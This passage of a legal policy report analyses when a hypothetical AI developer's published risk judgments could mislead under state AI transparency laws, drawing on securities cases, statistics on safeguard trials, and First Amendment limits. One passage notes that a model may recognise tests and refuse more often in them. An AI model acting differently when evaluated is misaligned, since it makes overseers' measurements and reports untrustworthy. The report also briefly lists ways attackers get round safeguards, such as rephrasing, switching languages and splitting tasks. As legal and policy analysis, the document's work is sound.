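| One of the seven reviewers dissented | Not misleading, unless the dissenter had important expertise that the others lacked | Same result; a record showing that the panel considered the objection would help Cedar claim the exemption |
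| An outside evaluator warned that the testing was inadequate | Probably misleading, because the warning undermines the basis investors would expect | Probably misleading; Cedar knew about the warning, so it would struggle to show that leaving it out was reasonable |
| The inquiry was sound, but the judgment proved wrong | No liability, because a sincere opinion is not a guarantee | No penalty; even if a mistaken opinion counts as "false", the exemption should cover it |
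| Cedar redacted the basis for its judgment | Not misleading for that reason alone, but misleading if the hidden material conflicts with what investors would infer | Same result; the permission to redact does not create an exception to the ban on misleading statements |
| Cedar admitted that its tests were weak | Not misleading if the admission is specific enough | Probably not misleading, but weak tests could separately violate Cedar's framework |

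If Cedar did not test the released version, the legal outcome depends mainly on what it changed after the tests. The old results still apply if engineers only corrected how the model displays dates, but they are little guide to the released model if engineers spent two more weeks training it on biology papers. California requires Cedar to explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, and a court could use that explanation to judge whether the change mattered.

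Cedar might also have made an honest mistake. If an engineer mislabeled a file and everyone thought the tests had covered the final version, California's exemption would probably protect the company, but Section 11 would not.

The dissenting reviewer closely resembles the junior lawyer in Kagan's example. But Kagan was discussing an opinion about legality, and people may care more about a minority view when a mistake could kill them. A passenger, for example, might want to know that one of seven engineers expected the plane to crash. When courts decide whether information about a possible event is material, they consider how serious the event would be as well as how likely it is.

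Even so, omitting an important fact is not enough to fail the *Omnicare* test. The dissent must also conflict with what readers took from the sentence, and few people would infer that seven experts were unanimous about something so uncertain. Cedar would be more likely to fail if it wrote "our biology experts agree" when the dissenter was the panel's only biologist.

Cedar has a harder time leaving out the evaluator's warning, partly because the law requires it to summarize the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. If Cedar writes that an evaluator examined its tests, and then that the risk is acceptably low, readers will assume that the evaluator had no serious objection.

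Cedar's best reply is *Sanofi*, in which the Second Circuit held that Genzyme had not misled its investors, even though it did not tell them that the FDA kept criticizing the company's trials. But the FDA had told Genzyme what kind of result could overcome the agency's doubts. Cedar could make the same argument if its evaluator had asked for 200 more trials and Cedar had run them, but not if the evaluator had said that the tests could not detect the danger. The court also relied on the fact that Genzyme's investors were sophisticated, and Cedar cannot assume the same of the public.

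Scalia's approach would help Cedar more. He accepted that an opinion can imply that the speaker knows of no fact incompatible with it, but he described the common-law test for this as demanding. The opinion had to be so far from the truth that no reasonable person in the speaker's position could have held it. One evaluator's criticism would seldom prove that.

A catastrophe after a sound inquiry would probably create the most public pressure for a penalty, but the case for one under the false-statement clause would be weak. The attorney general would still have good reason to examine Cedar's records, because Cedar's managers might have ignored its reviewers' warning about the danger that caused the disaster.

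### What redactions hide

When Cedar redacts a published document, both states require it to describe what kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. For example, Cedar might write that it removed two pages of biological test results because they could help an attacker.

Cedar could argue that such a notice warns people not to infer anything about the missing pages, but this is only partly convincing. The notice shows that evidence is missing, yet Cedar still asks people to accept its conclusion, and they will assume the hidden pages support it. Lord Justice Bowen's reasoning about the hotel tenant also applies, because an opinion implies more about the facts when only the speaker knows them.

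Suppose the two pages contain the evaluator's warning. Some details might be dangerous to publish, such as a list of questions the safeguards fail to block. But the law permits only "necessary" redactions, and Cedar could usually disclose that an evaluator had objected without revealing those details. If that were impossible, it could leave out its claim that the risk is acceptably low.

Investors would find it hard to identify what Cedar had left out. California's attorney general is in a better position, because Cedar must keep the full version.

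### How specific an admission must be

A vague caveat may not be enough to keep Cedar's sentence from misleading people. *Himmelstein*, the case about the landlord-tenant manual, illustrates the problem. The buyers complained that the manual left out significant parts of New York's rent laws, but the publisher had stated in its sales terms that it did not guarantee the "accuracy, reliability or currentness" of the contents.

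Rivera wrote that a disclaimer must address the alleged deception precisely and is no defense as a matter of law if the overall impression remains misleading. As a contrast, she cited a case about life insurers that had told customers they could stop paying premiums after a certain date. The insurers had warned that future dividends were not guaranteed but had not revealed how closely the promised date depended on dividends and interest rates.

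She still ruled for the publisher, treating its disclaimer as if it covered completeness. Judge Fahey dissented and would have let the claim proceed. The majority's reading was generous to the publisher, because a manual can omit half the law even if everything in it is accurate and up to date.

An equally generous court might accept "all evaluations have limitations" from Cedar. Under the strict standard that Rivera stated, Cedar would need to write something like "We tested for two days, and our tests could not rule out serious help with biological weapons." Readers might wonder why Cedar still considered the risk acceptable, but they would know how little testing it had done.

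### A claimed failure rate of less than 1 in 10,000

Suppose Cedar adds a number to its report: "We believe fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests for help with a biological weapon get past our safeguards." Cedar ran 300 independent trials, and the safeguards blocked the request every time.

This result does not support the claim. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5 percent of the time:

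(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 percent

Statisticians often use a shortcut called the rule of three, dividing 3 by the number of clean trials. Here, 3/300 is also 1 percent. Cedar's tests therefore give good evidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent, but that limit is 100 times the rate Cedar claimed.

To support its claim at the same level of confidence, Cedar would need enough clean trials to bring the upper bound down to 1 in 10,000:

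(1 − 0.0001)^*n* = 0.05

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

That is about 30,000 trials, all of them without a failure. If one trial failed, Cedar would need about 47,400 in total.

The 300 trials also do little to distinguish excellent safeguards from much worse ones. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, Cedar would see no failures about 97 percent of the time. If the rate were ten times as high, Cedar would still see none about 74 percent of the time.

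Cedar's figure could still be correct, and the company might have other evidence for it, such as years of experience with the same safeguards. But the trials alone should not persuade someone who began with no view. If that person thought every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely beforehand, 300 clean trials would justify only about 3 percent confidence that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. An engineer who knew the safeguards well might reasonably start out more optimistic, but then the claim would depend mostly on what the engineer already believed.

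Because Cedar gave a precise figure, investors would probably assume that it had run enough trials to support it. If it had not, the sentence could mislead them even if Cedar sincerely believed it and it was correct. In California, Cedar would find it hard to call the claim reasonable, because any statistician on its staff could have quickly found the problem.

The choice of reader matters if Cedar discloses the 300 trials next to its number. An expert could do the calculation and see that the evidence was weak, but many other readers would take 300 trials without a failure as confirmation of the number. Cedar could inform both by writing, "We found no failures in 300 trials, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1 percent."

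### Why trials may not represent real use

Even 30,000 clean trials would support Cedar's claim only if they resembled the requests people will make. The trials may also be less independent than they look. If Cedar wrote 30 requests and ran each one ten times, it would have 300 results but perhaps only 30 independent ones, which would raise the upper bound to almost 10 percent.

Attackers also choose their requests deliberately. They rephrase questions, switch languages, split a dangerous task into harmless-looking parts, and copy methods that worked for other people. If somebody publishes a reliable way around the safeguards, the failure rate for anyone who uses it could be close to 100 percent. Even without such a method, a person who made 1,000 independent attempts against safeguards with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have nearly a 10 percent chance of getting through at least once.

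The model might also recognize tests, as Anthropic acknowledged about its own models, and behave differently in them. If Cedar's model refused dangerous requests more often when it recognized a test, more trials of the same kind would make the measured refusal rate more precise, but it would still be higher than the rate in actual use.

Even an accurate failure rate would not be the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on how many people try and what they can do with an answer.

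### "We believe we complied with our framework"

This sentence, also in Cedar's transparency report, resembles the statements in *Omnicare* more closely than Cedar's judgment about risk does. Cedar and Omnicare each compared their own conduct with a written standard, and outsiders could not see most of the relevant records.

Omnicare's investors might have expected a legal inquiry, but Cedar's readers would more likely expect someone, lawyer or not, to have compared the framework's promises with what employees did. They have firm reason to, because California requires the framework to describe internal governance practices that ensure Cedar carries it out. If nobody made the comparison, the sentence would probably mislead investors under *Omnicare* and would probably also violate California's ban on misleading statements about compliance. Cedar could hardly claim that making the statement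 was reasonable.

Scalia would have less reason to excuse Cedar than Omnicare, which had volunteered its opinion. Cedar has a legal duty to follow its framework, and its transparency report must summarize the steps it took to do so. Cedar does not have to say that it believes it complied, but if it says so, Scalia would let people assume that it researched the matter carefully.

Cedar also wrote its own rules, so it should know what it meant by its promises, whereas a company can sincerely misunderstand an anti-kickback law that Congress wrote and courts interpret. A court would still have to ask how a reasonable reader would understand those promises, so Cedar's own interpretation should not settle the question.

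Suppose Cedar promises a review by "outside experts", then gives two former employees an afternoon to look at its biological tests. The head of safety, who drafted the promise, emails the managers to say that this is not what the promise means. Cedar's lawyers disagree, and the company announces that it believes it complied. Under *Omnicare*, a court would treat the email much like the attorney's warning about Omnicare's contract and consider the writer's status and expertise. The head of safety's objection would carry far more weight than a junior lawyer's doubts, because whoever drafted the promise is unusually well placed to know what it was supposed to mean.

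Cedar could avoid most of this problem by writing, "We count former employees as outside experts, and two of them reviewed our tests for an afternoon." Readers could then decide whether Cedar had kept its promise.

A true statement about compliance can also make a risk judgment more misleading. If Cedar writes that it complied with its framework and that the risk is acceptably low, many people will treat the first claim as support for the second. If Cedar's evaluator had warned that the tests could not detect the danger, Cedar could accurately write that it had run every test and still mislead readers about how much it knew about the risk.

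## Arguments for and against reading risk judgments this way

Judges could apply the *Omnicare* test to statements like Cedar's, but they would first need a reason to borrow it from securities law. Lawyers and scholars seem to have written almost nothing on this question, so the arguments on each side are this report's own analysis, drawn from neighboring areas of law.

The law firm Cooley comes closest to the basis reading. It points out that if a catastrophe caused a developer's share price to fall, investors could use the quarterly summaries of employees' anonymous reports to argue that the company knew its public statements about risk were false. Under that reading, investors suing under Section 11 would not need to prove that the company knew this, because leaving out a serious internal warning could make even a sincere statement misleading.

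### Why the rule fits

Lord Justice Bowen held a hotel owner to his praise of a tenant because the owner knew the facts better than the buyer did. That reasoning applies at least as well to AI. A developer knows which tests it ran, how hard its staff tried to draw out dangerous abilities, and who objected, while the public knows little beyond what the developer publishes.

Anyone can question a released model and look for weaknesses, so a skeptic could answer that outsiders are less helpless than bidders at an auction. But outsiders usually can't switch off the safeguards, read the developer's records or examine models used only internally. They also start work after the release, when people may already have relied on the developer's statement.

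The documents are also formal, and the law requires them. That should matter even to a judge who prefers Justice Scalia's view, because he let investors assume that a company had carefully researched the information it has to provide. The fit is imperfect, because California requires a large developer to summarize its risk assessments and their results, but not to declare the risk acceptable. Scalia also assumed that managers are experts on the required topics, while a developer is an expert on its model but perhaps not on how many people would try to build a weapon with it. The developer can still consult an expert on that question, or tell readers that it did not.

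This argument is weaker for a casual remark on a podcast, but the *Omnicare* test already allows for the difference.

If courts protected every sincere opinion, developers could also use "we believe" to publish half-truths. Cedar could persuade itself that a critical evaluator was mistaken, leave out the criticism, and tell the public that the risk was acceptably low. California's legislators seem to have rejected this result, because they exempted only statements that were reasonable as well as made in good faith. A defender of the sincerity reading could reply that the exemption matters only once a statement is false or misleading, and that a sincere opinion is neither. The exemption would then protect honest mistakes about facts and be irrelevant to opinions. The text may permit this reading, but it would be a strange one for a law about catastrophic risk, where many of the most important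 statements are opinions.

Finally, courts can apply the rule even though they cannot measure the risk. A judge can find out from test logs, emails and witnesses whether Cedar tested the model it released and what its evaluator told Cedar.

### Penalties instead of damages

Section 11 compensates misled buyers, but under California's act only the attorney general can sue, and the state can win a penalty even if nobody relied on the statement or lost anything. A developer could argue that a rule for compensating buyers does not belong in a law that punishes, especially since courts expect such laws to give fair warning of what they forbid.

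This difference affects the consequences of misleading the public more than it affects what a sentence means. Justice Kagan drew on common-law cases about ordinary sales, and the Ninth Circuit later applied her reasoning to fraud claims, which have different remedies and a different standard of fault from Section 11. The AI acts are also more lenient toward the speaker because they have a good-faith exemption and smaller penalties. California's maximum for one violation is a twentieth of Omnicare's settlement.

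Having a single enforcer protects developers from the opportunistic suits that often follow a fall in share prices. But it gives one elected official wide discretion. An attorney general could pursue a company for political reasons or ignore a serious violation by an important local employer. Adopting the *Omnicare* standard would not solve either problem, though a judge would still have to agree that the statement was misleading before the state could collect a penalty.

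### Judging the inquiry without judging the risk

The rule would help the state only in some cases, because readers have no clear idea how much work to expect behind a claim about catastrophic risk. The attorney general would have to show what readers inferred, and should usually lose where their expectations are unsettled. The state could win against a developer that did almost nothing, broke a published promise about testing or hid a serious warning. It would have a much weaker case if it argued that a developer that tested for five weeks needed to test for ten.

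Disputes about the quality of an inquiry are harder to resolve. If an attorney general sued over a survey like the one METR criticized in its review of Anthropic's February rating, the judge would have to decide whether the survey's flaws seriously undermined the conclusion, which is hard to do without forming a view of the risk. A judge who thought a catastrophe likely might consider the survey reckless, while another might see only a minor defect. After a disaster, almost any inquiry would look inadequate.

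Kagan tried to prevent this kind of second-guessing by requiring investors to identify particular omitted facts and by letting companies leave out ordinary internal disagreement. The first safeguard is weaker against an attorney general, who can demand a company's records before suing and search them for omitted facts. Courts could compensate by considering only what the developer knew when it made the statement. They could also follow the Second Circuit in *Sanofi* and decline to find a statement misleading just because of a genuine dispute about methods.

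Judges would still be unable to separate the two questions in some cases, but they would face that problem in every case if they asked directly whether the risk was low.

### Whether developers would say less

Omnicare warned that companies would stop sharing opinions. Kagan answered that sellers have strong reasons to keep promoting their goods. AI developers do too, because their customers, investors and regulators all want to hear that a model is safe.

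Large developers also have less freedom to stay silent than Omnicare, which could have deleted its two sentences about legality. Cedar has to summarize its risk assessments for each new model.

But it could meet that duty while leaving out its conclusion. It might report that the model answered 40 of 100 difficult biology questions correctly without saying how dangerous that is. A specialist could get some use from the score, but most people could not. For them, the conclusion is the most useful part of the report, but a cautious lawyer would want to cut it first.

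Developers could also drop explanations that no law requires. In August 2026, Anthropic published a detailed case for its misalignment rating, which gave critics far more to attack than a short summary would have. California's ban had been in force for seven months by then, so the prospect of a penalty evidently did not stop the company from publishing it. That is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic is only one developer, and no court had yet decided how much such an opinion implies.

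Other developers might still state their conclusions but hedge all of them. If every system card includes the sentence "our evaluations have limitations", readers cannot tell which developers have serious doubts. Courts could discourage this by giving weight only to caveats that address the missing fact, the standard that Judge Rivera stated in *Himmelstein*. Developers would then protect themselves best by making their caveats specific.

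Some lawyers already give similar advice to companies that talk about AI. Law360's *Operational AI Washing* recommends stating present facts plainly and putting any projection in a separate sentence, worded as an opinion. A developer that followed this advice might write, "We ran 300 trials and saw no failures. We believe the risk is low." Investigators could check the first sentence but not the second.

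If an employee's warning can become evidence against a developer, managers may discourage people from writing warnings down, or choose evaluators who seldom object, and outsiders would not see this happen. California's whistleblower protections work against this. The good-faith exemption does too, because a developer without records will find it harder to show that its statement was reasonable. But neither removes the incentive, which is probably a more serious drawback of adopting the rule than developers saying less in public, because it could make risk assessments worse.

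### The First Amendment and compelled opinions

The duty to publish makes silence harder, but it may also be vulnerable in court. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use for laws that compel speech:

- Under strict scrutiny, the usual test, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive.
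- Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- Under the test from *Zauderer* (1985), a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws survive.

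In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories of content such as hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference. Companies could owe up to $15,000 per violation per day for misrepresenting or omitting required information. The court held that these reports were not commercial speech. Smith wrote that a company's existing policies might be commercial speech, but that its "opinions about and reasons for those policies are different in character and kind".

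California argued that it only wanted transparency, and that companies without such policies did not have to adopt any. Smith replied that what matters is what the state wants companies to be transparent about. He thought the state could have tried something less intrusive, such as asking companies whether they moderated a category without making them define it. California did not argue that the law could survive strict scrutiny, and the court ordered the trial judge to block the provisions while the case continued.

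Three weeks earlier, Smith (2024), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, had considered a law requiring online businesses to report on the risks their services posed to children. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the court blocked the requirement because it would make businesses give opinions about harmful content. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, welcomed the decision and expected it to cast doubt on other laws that require risk assessments, including AI laws.

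*Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on November 9, 2026, is even more relevant. Business groups had challenged two California climate laws, which Stempel (2026) described in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* as the first of their kind in the country. A divided Ninth Circuit panel let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The majority compared this information to "product warnings in capital markets", according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

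The panel held that the state probably could not require two other kinds of disclosure: emissions by suppliers, customers and other third parties, and reports on the financial risks of climate change. The majority thought third-party emissions had too little to do with a company's own operations for their disclosure to count as commercial speech. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the risk reports would have required companies to predict uncertain matters, such as future legislation, and to make value judgments about how climate change should influence their business.

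California's AI act requires developers to publish a mixture of these things. The result of a test that Cedar ran last month resembles a company's own emissions data. An assessment of catastrophic risk is more like a climate-risk report, because it involves predictions and often depends on what third parties will do with the model. The state can answer that Cedar is assessing its own product against thresholds it chose itself. This difference is real, but *X Corp.* suggests it may not be enough. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have also struck down mandatory cancer warnings about two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the danger. Scientists also disagree about catastrophic risk from AI.

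The climate decision is preliminary, and Ninth Circuit rulings do not bind courts in New York or Illinois. The Ninth Circuit also has before it xAI's challenge to a California law that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. In March, a federal judge refused to block the law, finding that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare models, but said xAI might still win later.

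xAI appealed. Legal experts fear that the appeals court could undermine AI transparency laws generally, Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports. A brief on the other side, Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that large companies control information people need in order to make decisions as consumers and citizens.

These cases are about making companies speak, whereas the false-statement clauses punish them for misleading people. States have much more freedom to punish misleading speech, at least when it is commercial. The basis reading also makes the clauses easier to defend, because California would penalize Cedar only for misleading people about facts, such as whether anyone had tested the model, and not for a mistaken opinion on a disputed question. The U.S. Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Milkovich*, when it let people sue for libel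 over an opinion that implied false facts.

Under Scalia's approach, readers may expect more research behind a statement because the law requires developers to publish it. But that requirement also exposes the law to a First Amendment challenge. If courts struck down the duty to publish risk assessments but kept the ban on misleading statements, developers' opinions would become voluntary, like Omnicare's, and they could easily avoid liability by staying silent.

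Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments. A state could require developers to publish how many trials they ran, which evaluators they used and what objections they received, and make any conclusion optional. Readers would then have much of the basis for judging the risk, even if the developer never called it acceptable. The state would still need evidence to justify such a law. In the climate case, California said it wanted to prevent misleading claims, but the panel found no proof that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people.

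### Other ways to treat the same sentence

Suppose Cedar publishes the sentence "We believe the catastrophic risk from this model is acceptably low" after two engineers with no biology training test the model for two days. Cedar's managers sincerely think this testing was enough, and nobody has told them otherwise. Six months later, independent specialists test the model thoroughly and agree that the risk is low.

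Besides borrowing the *Omnicare* standard, a state could judge Cedar only on whether it sincerely believed its risk judgment, adopt the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) rule for advertisers, or have an independent auditor examine the basis for that judgment.

| Approach | Central question | Likely result for Cedar | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincerity alone | Did Cedar believe the sentence? | Not misleading | Rewards developers for not looking |
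| *Omnicare* | Did Cedar omit facts that conflict with what readers would infer about its inquiry? | Probably misleading | Readers' expectations are partly unsettled |
| FTC rule | Did Cedar have a reasonable basis before it made the claim? | A violation, if the claim is objective | "Acceptably low" may not be an objective claim |
| Independent audit | Do Cedar's records support the sentence? | The auditor reports a weak basis | Depends on the auditor's access and independence |

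Under a sincerity test, developers would know how to comply, courts could stay out of scientific disputes, and the state would never penalize an honest opinion. The test would also catch some of the worst conduct, such as managers reassuring the public while telling each other that a model is dangerous. But it is easier to believe that a model is safe if nobody has run the difficult tests, so Cedar would be better protected if it stopped testing after two days than if it continued and began to have doubts.

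The FTC has required more of advertisers since at least the 1980s. In a policy statement attached to a 1984 decision, it reasoned that an objective claim about a product implies a reasonable basis, because consumers would be less likely to rely on the claim if they knew there was none. The advertiser must have that basis before publishing the claim. If an ad includes the words "tests prove", the advertiser must have at least the level of support it advertises.

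If the ad does not indicate a particular level of support, and no other evidence shows what consumers expect, the FTC decides how much support is reasonable. It considers the type of claim and product, the consequences of a false claim, the benefits of a true one, the cost of obtaining evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field think is enough. Unlike a plaintiff under *Omnicare*, an enforcer therefore does not have to begin by proving what readers inferred.

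Most of these factors count against Cedar. A false claim about catastrophic risk could lead to many deaths, and a large developer can afford more than two days of testing. Cedar's best defense would be that "acceptably low" is not an objective claim. That defense would fail for "fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests get past our safeguards", but it might work for a bare risk judgment. The FTC's rule would then not cover the sentence that matters most to the public. *Omnicare* avoids this gap because Kagan held that an opinion can mislead by omission.

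Courts could usefully adopt the FTC's treatment of later evidence whichever approach they prefer. The specialists' findings would not excuse Cedar, which had no reasonable basis when it made the claim. But the FTC may decline to sue over a claim that proves true, or may issue a narrower order. The FTC's treatment is more sensible than the Second Circuit's in *Philip Morris*, where the court treated a regulator's later agreement as settling whether the company's interpretation had been reasonable. Adopting it would also clarify that a correct conclusion does not make up for a careless inquiry under California's exemption, which is ambiguous on this point.

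An audit has the advantage that someone examines the records even if nobody sues. The auditor could read pages that Cedar redacted and might discover the two-day test before the model's release. But the compliance audits Illinois will require may not be that thorough. METR's reviews come closer to examining the basis of a risk judgment, though their depth has varied.

A favorable audit should not settle whether a company misled readers, either. The FTC takes a similar position on industry groups that review advertising. Their approval does not automatically protect an advertiser, and the agency judges each case for itself. If Cedar received a critical audit and never mentioned it, a court would still have to decide whether the omission misled readers, so audits cannot replace a rule about what opinions imply. An auditor's conclusion that Cedar's testing was "adequate" would also be an opinion.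 Legislators could make it more informative by requiring the auditor to list the tests, warnings and records it examined.
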